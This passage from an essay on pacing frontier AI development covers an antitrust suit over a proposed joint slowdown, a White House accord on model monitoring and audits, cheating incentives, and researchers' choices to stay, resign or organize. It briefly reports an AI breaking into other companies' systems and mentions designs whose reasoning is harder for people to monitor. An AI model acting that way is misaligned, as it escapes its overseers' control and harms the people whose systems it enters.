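On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

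The plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies that day as acceptance, which would mean the companies made the agreement "in public." They use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs took these statements as proof of intent.

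The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing with one another to slow down. They do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. They also do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

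The public replies seem to be weak evidence of a deal. Musk shared the essay and wrote "Dario is right," which endorsed the argument but promised nothing. None of the four executives named a speed, a date or a limit on training. The September exchange was too vague to work as a pacing agreement, and that vagueness is also the companies' best defense. Lehane's remark is more awkward for them, although rivals can work together on safety without slowing anything down.

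SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and take it to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. Koenig (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27. The judge refused to let the company separate, according to a November 16 report, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

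A company could have to defend itself in separate courts for agreeing to slow down and for not stopping. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on November 12, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI.

#### Exemption or guidance

Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations." By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much wider exemption, broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

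Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. In a speech that lawyers quote on Mondaq, he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the big labs wanted protection from smaller competitors. The other agency, the Justice Department, was friendlier but saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. On September 17 he added that none had asked for one, according to *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* in the Argentine outlet Perfil.

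Companies that had just said publicly that they couldn't coordinate without the government's help should have asked for that meeting. They may have preferred to deal with Congress, which can give more protection than an agency. But they had almost nothing to lose by asking, and any one of them could have done it alone.

Lawyers describe several ways for rival developers to work together on safety without a new law. In a 2014 statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that rivals may usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and Woodward has considered updating the statement to cover AI. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department answers in a business-review letter, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Rivals can set standards through an independent body, or register a joint research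 venture, which limits the damages they could owe. Miller argues that these options leave more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

All of them are safer for sharing information than for slowing development. The 2014 statement concerned threats and defenses, and the lawyers on Mondaq doubt that it would cover agreements about the pace of development or release timing. Guidance describes only what the agencies will do. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers can still sue.

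The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted rejected an exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow one for a written plan that officials can read, with an end date and an outside evaluator.

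Antitrust law treats the steps of a coordinated pause differently. A lab that tells its rivals what its model can do, so that they can check their own, is doing something close to the threat-sharing of 2014. If each rival then decides for itself to pause, there may be no agreement to challenge. Promising each other beforehand that all will pause is much riskier. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as an auditor, could pass on the warnings and so avoid some of the antitrust problems. But if the labs have also promised each other to obey the auditor, a court could still treat the arrangement as a deal between competitors. A law requiring the pause avoids this difficulty, and competitors are allowed to ask for such a law together.

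### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration gave the companies a different kind of agreement. On September 29, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a one-page document with the president. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its terms at length. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Each company promised four layers of control:

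- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them if they don't
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

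The agreement does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories set no ceiling on computing power, no waiting period between models and no test result that would stop a training run. An auditor's report might lead a careful board to delay a model, but the company promised only to fix any problem the auditor found.

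The Accord does better on some of the four requirements than on others. It names its participants, and hiring an auditor is a defined act that one company can complete. Verification is weaker because the signatories have no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different standards. The Accord includes no response to a breach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

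On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which CNA lists. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The deadlines still make the companies' promises easier to check, since after December 31 anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

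The most useful part for pacing may be a promise to "meet regularly" and set standards. Six companies that meet about audits could also discuss what counts as failing one, which is the gap in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), a commentary published by Legal 500, notes the paradox that the government invited companies to regulate themselves together while subscribers were suing some of them for doing so, and gave them no immunity. Ferguson, the FTC chair who complained of moat-digging, is one of the task force's four leaders. His agency could act against the companies, but they meet with him and could show him a draft.

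### Trump, China and those who have signed nothing

Trump's own view makes a pace limit unlikely while the decision is his. At the signing he described AI as a contest with one winner and probably no second place. On that view, a joint slowdown by American companies only helps the other side. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has a different objection to Amodei's proposals. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators but small makers of specialized models can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The same article reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

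The president has been a little more open to cooperation in his actions than in his words. The hotline for AI incidents, which came out of a state visit in September, provides part of the notification step in coordinated pausing. It connects two governments that trust each other far less than American labs do, but it doesn't commit either government to do anything after a call.

Amodei's plan gives some support to the complaint in *Global Times* that he wants to hold China back. He wants the United States to seek international coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls," which keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands. A Chinese official could fairly read this as an offer to slow down together after putting one side at a disadvantage. Amodei would reply that the controls give democracies time to be careful. Both can be right, in which case the controls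 make an American slowdown easier and a joint one with China harder.

China's absence from an agreement matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a complete American halt of 90 days would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and a year's halt would use up all of it. A partial slowdown would use up less. The objection that China won't stop is therefore strong against an indefinite pause by Americans alone but weak against a 90-day agreement. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

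Other governments want a broader agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the idea, according to Ya Libnan. Almost every government could agree to that principle, but it would not specify what a developer must do, such as how fast to train its next model.

Most of the 47 makers of language models that the OECD counted have signed nothing. Microsoft is not among the six signatories, although its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation." How much these absences matter depends on the danger. Slowing progress toward AI that builds its own successors requires agreement only among the few companies near the frontier, but keeping models from helping criminals requires many more developers to agree, since a criminal can download a weaker model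 and remove its safeguards. Advocates of AI safety make this point in reply to Sacks, who asks for small models to be left alone.

### What a signatory owes when others stay out or cheat

A company that never signed hasn't broken a promise, so the signatories can't treat it as a cheat. Their own obligations depend on whether enough developers have signed. In the five-developer case, if four sign and Meta stays out, the four should keep their word even if they resent Meta's free ride, because their slowing still reduces the risk. If only three sign, an agreement that requires at least four signatories never takes effect.

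Some harms have no threshold. Suppose five labs need to cut their training by a total of 100 units, 20 each, and one refuses. The other four could cut 25 each, or cut 20 each and leave the total 20 short. Under Murphy's limit they would be allowed to stop at 20, though the limit is least convincing in an emergency. The signatories can avoid arguing about this during a crisis by stating in the agreement whether the others must make up an absent member's share.

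Cheating is different because the honest companies slowed down relying on the cheat's word. They are entitled to respond, and the prospect of a response helps hold the agreement together. But they should first be sure that the cheating happened. Suppose an evaluator reports on four honest companies every two weeks for 90 days, which makes 24 reports, and each report has a 5 percent chance of making a false accusation. The chance of at least one false accusation is then about 71 percent, so a company that quits on the first bad report will probably quit over a mistake. If every accusation must survive a second, independent check that is equally reliable, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

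After a confirmed breach, the companies that kept the agreement are no longer obliged to continue a slowdown that can't succeed. They should still keep the safeguards that never depended on a rival, such as outside evaluators and strong protection for model weights, and be ready to slow down again if the violator returns to compliance. Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment with conditional cooperators shows the danger of overreacting, since people who each give slightly less than the others soon end up giving nothing.

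The threat of a response deters cheating better when the others find out faster. If the values in the prisoner's dilemma table are what a lab gains each day, each lab gets 3 while both slow. A lab that secretly races gets 4 until its rival notices, after which both race and get 2. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheating lab gains 1 a day before discovery and loses 1 a day from then until the agreement would have ended, so it comes out ahead only if discovery takes more than half of the time left. With discovery after 14 days, a lab that cheats on the first day of a 90-day agreement gains 14 and loses 76.

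A lab that cheats 20 days before the agreement ends gains 14 days and loses only 6. During the last four weeks, a lab gains more than it loses by cheating, and each lab knows this is also true of its rival, so each has a reason to cheat first. The labs can prevent this by deciding whether to renew the agreement while at least 28 days remain, so that cheating always loses a lab more than it gains.

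## What an individual researcher can do

A lab that breaks a pacing agreement can hide a training run from its rivals for a while, but not from the engineers who start it. Employees know what their company is doing and do the work that a slowdown would limit, so the four steps for sorting advice apply to them too. A researcher can join a lab, stay, leave, refuse a task or speak in public without waiting for anyone, but a strike needs colleagues. How much good she does by leaving or refusing depends largely on who takes over her work.

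### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in 1973, in the same essay as Jim and the captives. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist says that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

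Someone who judges acts only by their results will tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning probably gave the right answer for Jim, but he doubted that it could for George. It makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. George has built his life partly around convictions such as his opposition to this research, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to drop that conviction because another chemist would do the work more zealously. He called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and his convictions.

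A consequentialist can reply that George's misery in the job also counts as a bad result. Williams answered that if taking the job is right, George's distress about it is a mistake, and a consequentialist has little reason to give it much weight.

In a 1984 reply that is harder to dismiss, Peter Railton argued that the people who bring about the best results over a lifetime may not be those who calculate the consequences of each act, so a consequentialist can approve of being someone who refuses certain work even if one particular refusal does harm. This fits AI labs well, because managers have to plan around staff they know will never falsify a test, but can usually find an argument to persuade staff who will do anything if the expected results seem good enough.

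Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2000 that integrity is worth protecting only if a person's picture of himself is accurate. On her view, George has to find out what his refusal would do as well as consult his conscience.

Williams defends someone who refuses, but his argument doesn't imply that everyone at an AI lab should resign, because some of them took the job out of conviction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He presumably stays to reduce that chance, and leaving might violate his integrity as much as taking the job would violate George's.

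### How much progress leaves with her

George knows that his replacement is certain, immediate and keener than he is. A real employee has to estimate all three.

Suppose a researcher adds 10 units of progress a year to her lab's models. If she leaves and the lab takes six months to replace her with someone 90 percent as productive, the replacement adds 4.5 units in the first year, so the lab loses 5.5. It loses 1 unit in each later year. The other rows below change only the assumptions about the replacement.

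| Replacement | Progress lost in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After six months, 90 percent as productive | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| After six months, 20 percent more productive | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| After two years, 60 percent as productive | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |

The middle row is closest to George's case. If a worried researcher leaves and an enthusiast replaces her, the lab is slower for a year and has caught up after three years. From then on it is ahead of where it would have been if she had stayed.

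The bottom row describes a rare specialist. Frontier developers compete for a few people, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. The same report says that any deal the companies make with the Trump administration or with each other will need their leading scientists' approval. Such a specialist's departure removes three times as much progress as an ordinary researcher's, and a threat to leave may achieve more than leaving.

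The table covers only one lab. If the replacement comes from a rival, the vacancy moves there. In the top row, the rival then loses 4.5 units in the second half of the year, so the field loses the full 10 in the first year. If the researcher instead moves to a rival that would not otherwise have filled the post, the field gains 10 units and loses 5.5, so her move speeds it up.

Leaving has the opposite effect for safety staff, because the company loses work that the world wants done. Suppose a safety researcher adds 10 units of safety a year at her company and would add 6 at a nonprofit with fewer computers. If the company refills her post as in the top row, moving gains half a unit of safety in the first year and 5 in each later year. If the company leaves the post empty, moving loses 4 units every year. So she should ask whether the company would replace her. A company that neglects safety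 is the least likely to do so, which gives her a reason to stay if she can get anything done there.

### Working inside for the sake of safety

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's models possible, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026) that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone outside. His most personal argument is that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, and he suspects others of doing the same.

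Bengio has an interest in whether researchers leave AI companies, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says it lacks time and people. But Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, which weakens a common reason to stay, that nobody outside the companies can pay for serious research.

People who stay at AI companies usually give one of the reasons in NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Some think the benefits are worth the risk, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and many think a less careful company would get there first. Only the second reason, the need for access, applies directly to a safety researcher's choice, because the other two are arguments for the company to exist. Outside evaluators now have desks at Anthropic, so some access is possible without working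 for the company.

Another reason to join a lab is to raise the alarm at the critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is unlikely to work for a newcomer. Labs will probably restrict the most alarming information to senior staff, and do so more strictly as the stakes rise. Some senior staff already say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a new engineer is unlikely to see anything they don't. She can also blow the whistle only once, and needs clear evidence to do it well.

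Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wants staff to object much sooner than that. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that pressure from staff and outsiders has worked well for the small effort put into it, because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing recruits. He describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The order would have lapsed after 45 days. After heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the text. Wiblin thinks the main fault remained and asked the company's employees to keep pushing. The criticism he describes came mostly from outside,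 so the episode is clearer evidence that Anthropic responds to embarrassment than of what its staff can do.

These arguments don't settle the choice for everyone. The case for joining a capabilities team with a vague plan to be a good influence looks weakest, since the researcher contributes to progress from her first day and may never gain that influence. An experienced safety researcher at a company that would not replace her has the strongest case for staying. Either researcher can guard against Bengio's kind of self-deception by listing what would make her leave, before she has the salary and friendships, and giving the list to someone outside the company.

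### What the July signers asked for

Most worried employees haven't quit or refused any work, but many have signed statements. *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement published on July 28, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

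An early version of the site listed 1,171 names, and it listed 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it on August 2. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the evening the letter came out.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
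| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |

The shares are rough because the staff figures include people who sell software or write contracts, and nobody knows how many employees heard of the statement before it appeared. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than other staff. The senior signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but thezvi noticed that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

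The signers did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "They don't want a pause." The signers' own comments vary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

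Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, called the text "softpedaling" because it never says that AI might kill everyone. thezvi agreed that a blunter text would have been truer, but thought it would have lost many signatures. Both have a point, since a mild statement attracts more signatures, but each one is weaker evidence of what the signer would do.

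### Why a signature counts for more than one

One signature among 1,324 adds little to the total. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed anyway to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a neighbor privately tells Ann that Ben wants to run at dawn, and privately tells Ben that Ann does too. Each now knows what the other wants, but Ann doesn't know that Ben has been told about her. She has to consider that he might stay in bed because he doubts she'll come, so she may stay in bed too. If the neighbor tells them both together over dinner, what they want becomes common knowledge, and they'll run.

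A public list lets signers see who else has signed, whereas a thousand private letters to managers would have left the employees in Ann's position. Suppose that on a team of ten, each member would ask for a pause if at least four of the others would back her, and each thinks any given colleague has a 30 percent chance of being worried. She then puts the chance of enough support at about 27 percent. If she and four of those colleagues can see one another's names on a public list, she no longer has to guess whether she has enough support.

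This example falls short because signing a request to the government is not a promise to back a colleague against a manager. For that, employees would need a statement about what they themselves would do. But a worried researcher can at least use the July list to see whom to ask. Her own signature can also lead others to sign. If each signature leads to half of another on average, hers eventually adds two, including her own.

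The hotline with China is the closest thing to an international pacing tool that Washington has announced since the request. The signers addressed the government, but the companies have done more about pacing than the government has.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

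Coxon was more hopeful about coordination than most accounts of his resignation suggested. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he wrote that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements among American labs more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He objects that this replacement argument is partly self-fulfilling, since it comes true only if enough people act on it.

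In an interview the day after he resigned, published in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He expected that it would come under pressure to do so, and he thought its fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. He had been there four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes him more believable but has no bearing on whether he is right.

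Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Four days later Amodei published his essay on pacing, and the heads of the other big labs endorsed it. The timing alone doesn't establish that Coxon deserves the credit.

Coxon does seem to have had some effect. Hubinger and another team leader at Anthropic, Samuel Marks, publicly backed his account of what insiders believe. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public," in messages seen by the New York Times and quoted in Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Six people told Isaac and Conger that staff were now urging top executives to pause. That same week Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Coxon had revealed little that was new to his colleagues,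 but each of them now knew that the others, and the public, had heard it.

Much of the rest was under way before Coxon resigned. Altman had said in July that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios. Amodei had signed the July statement, Anthropic had called in June for a way to pause together, and OpenAI had halted training runs in August. The breach also helped push Coxon out, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so it may explain both his resignation and the executives' change of tone. An essay of 3,800 words could have been written in four days, or drafted earlier and held for the right time. The resignation most likely affected the timing, by making September a good month for several executives to say what they were already close to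 saying.

The progress OpenAI lost when he left was tiny by comparison. Even if he had been one of the rare specialists, losing a few months of one person's work would hardly be noticeable in a company of more than 5,000. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, and nothing suggests that the training stopped because he left.

Few resignations get that kind of attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril, and the companies did not change course in any comparable way afterwards. Coxon left seven weeks after an AI had broken into other companies. A researcher who plans to resign publicly can't expect as much attention as Coxon got, but she can choose when to leave.

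### Refusing together

AI staff have signed statements and protested together much more often than they have refused work together. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, describes how Sofia Liguori, who used machine learning at Google DeepMind to route electricity more efficiently, wanted to leave over the company's military contracts. A departing colleague put her in touch with a union drive in the London office, and she stayed another year to organize. She helped hold a demonstration in February 2026. In April, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, she used sick leave and vacation time to stop working, in what she called a personal sick-out. Google kept moving into military work, and she resigned in October. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said.

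Her cause was how people choose to use AI now, and she thinks talk of rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility. The lesson about method still applies. If only one person joins a sick-out, the company loses only that person's work.

Researchers at OpenAI had more success without any formal refusal. They helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states, according to 72news.ru. A source close to the Trump administration complained that they had "castrated" OpenAI and that it no longer counted as a leader on policy. Because the source was hostile, the complaint is fairly good evidence that the researchers had influence.

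Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees should go further and organize across companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a switch to a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. Organized staff at OpenAI could ask organized staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company built it. If they would, neither company has to fear that the other will build it first. Antitrust law restricts agreements between groups of workers less than agreements between companies, so employees may be able to make an agreement that their employers can't. The article acknowledges that this example is near the edge of the law, especially if the two chief executives had quietly arranged it. Meta or a Chinese lab could still build the design.

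A group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who want to organize. Its members may have little time to act. Astral Codex Ten expects that AI able to do research could start making researchers dispensable as soon as next year, and each improvement in that ability shortens the six months in the replacement example.

### What protects someone who speaks out

In the United States, federal labor law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A company may not fire them for joining a group or planning demands, but it may hire replacements during a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that political advocacy can be protected too, if it relates to the workers' interests as employees. Advocacy about safety team staffing or whistleblower protection probably qualifies. Advocacy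 about automated research might also qualify, since automation threatens researchers' jobs. Advocacy about human extinction probably doesn't, because extinction would be no worse for AI workers than for everyone else.

The law leaves out supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may have no such protection. Her safeguard is that she is hard to replace. A junior engineer has the legal right but is easier to replace, and enforcing the right may take years. Google fired about 28 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over its contract with Israel's government, saying they had disrupted its offices. The workers filed a complaint that month, and two and a half years later HR NEWS found no report of an outcome.

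California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Frontier developers can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. The protection doesn't cover posts on social media. Coxon, who worked on pretraining and wrote on X, would probably have fallen outside it on both counts.

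Contracts can also silence people. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements not to criticize them. Sherry explains in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that those who spoke out risked losing shares they had already earned. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI when he accused it of recklessness, which suggests that he, at least, no longer feared losing them.

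The greatest danger now may be a dispute over confidential information. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and, in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Balesni said that he had never shared company secrets and that managers had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor, and said they had worked with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders.

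OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, so neither outsiders nor the former colleagues of those fired can judge who is right. Much of the harm comes from colleagues not knowing. If staff don't know which conversation with METR got someone fired, the safe course is to have none. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to stop working with METR. METR's joint test of OpenAI's monitoring, published three weeks later, is weak evidence against that, though the work may have begun before the firings.

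An employee who plans to expose something should talk to a lawyer before complaining inside the company, because managers can easily connect the complaint to a later leak. Psst, a nonprofit, gives tech workers this kind of advice. Some companies also check how often each person has opened a leaked document, on the theory that people agonizing over it read it more.

### Refusing a task and organizing colleagues

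Some tasks are wrong whatever anyone else does. An engineer whose manager asks her to hide a failed test from an outside evaluator should refuse, even if a colleague will soon do it instead, because on Kutz's account of complicity she would share authorship of the deception by agreeing. She can refuse on her own, without estimating the effects of refusing.

Most work at a lab, such as making a training run 2 percent more efficient, wrongs nobody by itself, and any harm it does comes from being a small part of a race. If a researcher on her own refuses to do it, a colleague takes over and she may lose her job. The duty to organize, which is vague for companies, is quite definite for her, because the people she has to persuade work down the corridor.

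Suppose a company needs a team of twelve to start a risky training run and can't go ahead if five of them refuse. One member has decided to refuse. If each of the other eleven would independently refuse with probability 0.1, the chance that the run stops is about 2 percent. If she first spends a month talking to them and raises that probability to 0.4, the chance is about 70 percent. The conversations raise the chance far more than her refusal does, and she gives up less by having them, at least where managers tolerate them. Since October, OpenAI's staff have had less reason to assume that their managers do.

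The duty also depends on how much each person has to lose. A chief scientist who could easily get a job at a competitor can call the meeting at little risk. An engineer on a work visa, who might have to leave the country if she lost her job, does enough by attending.
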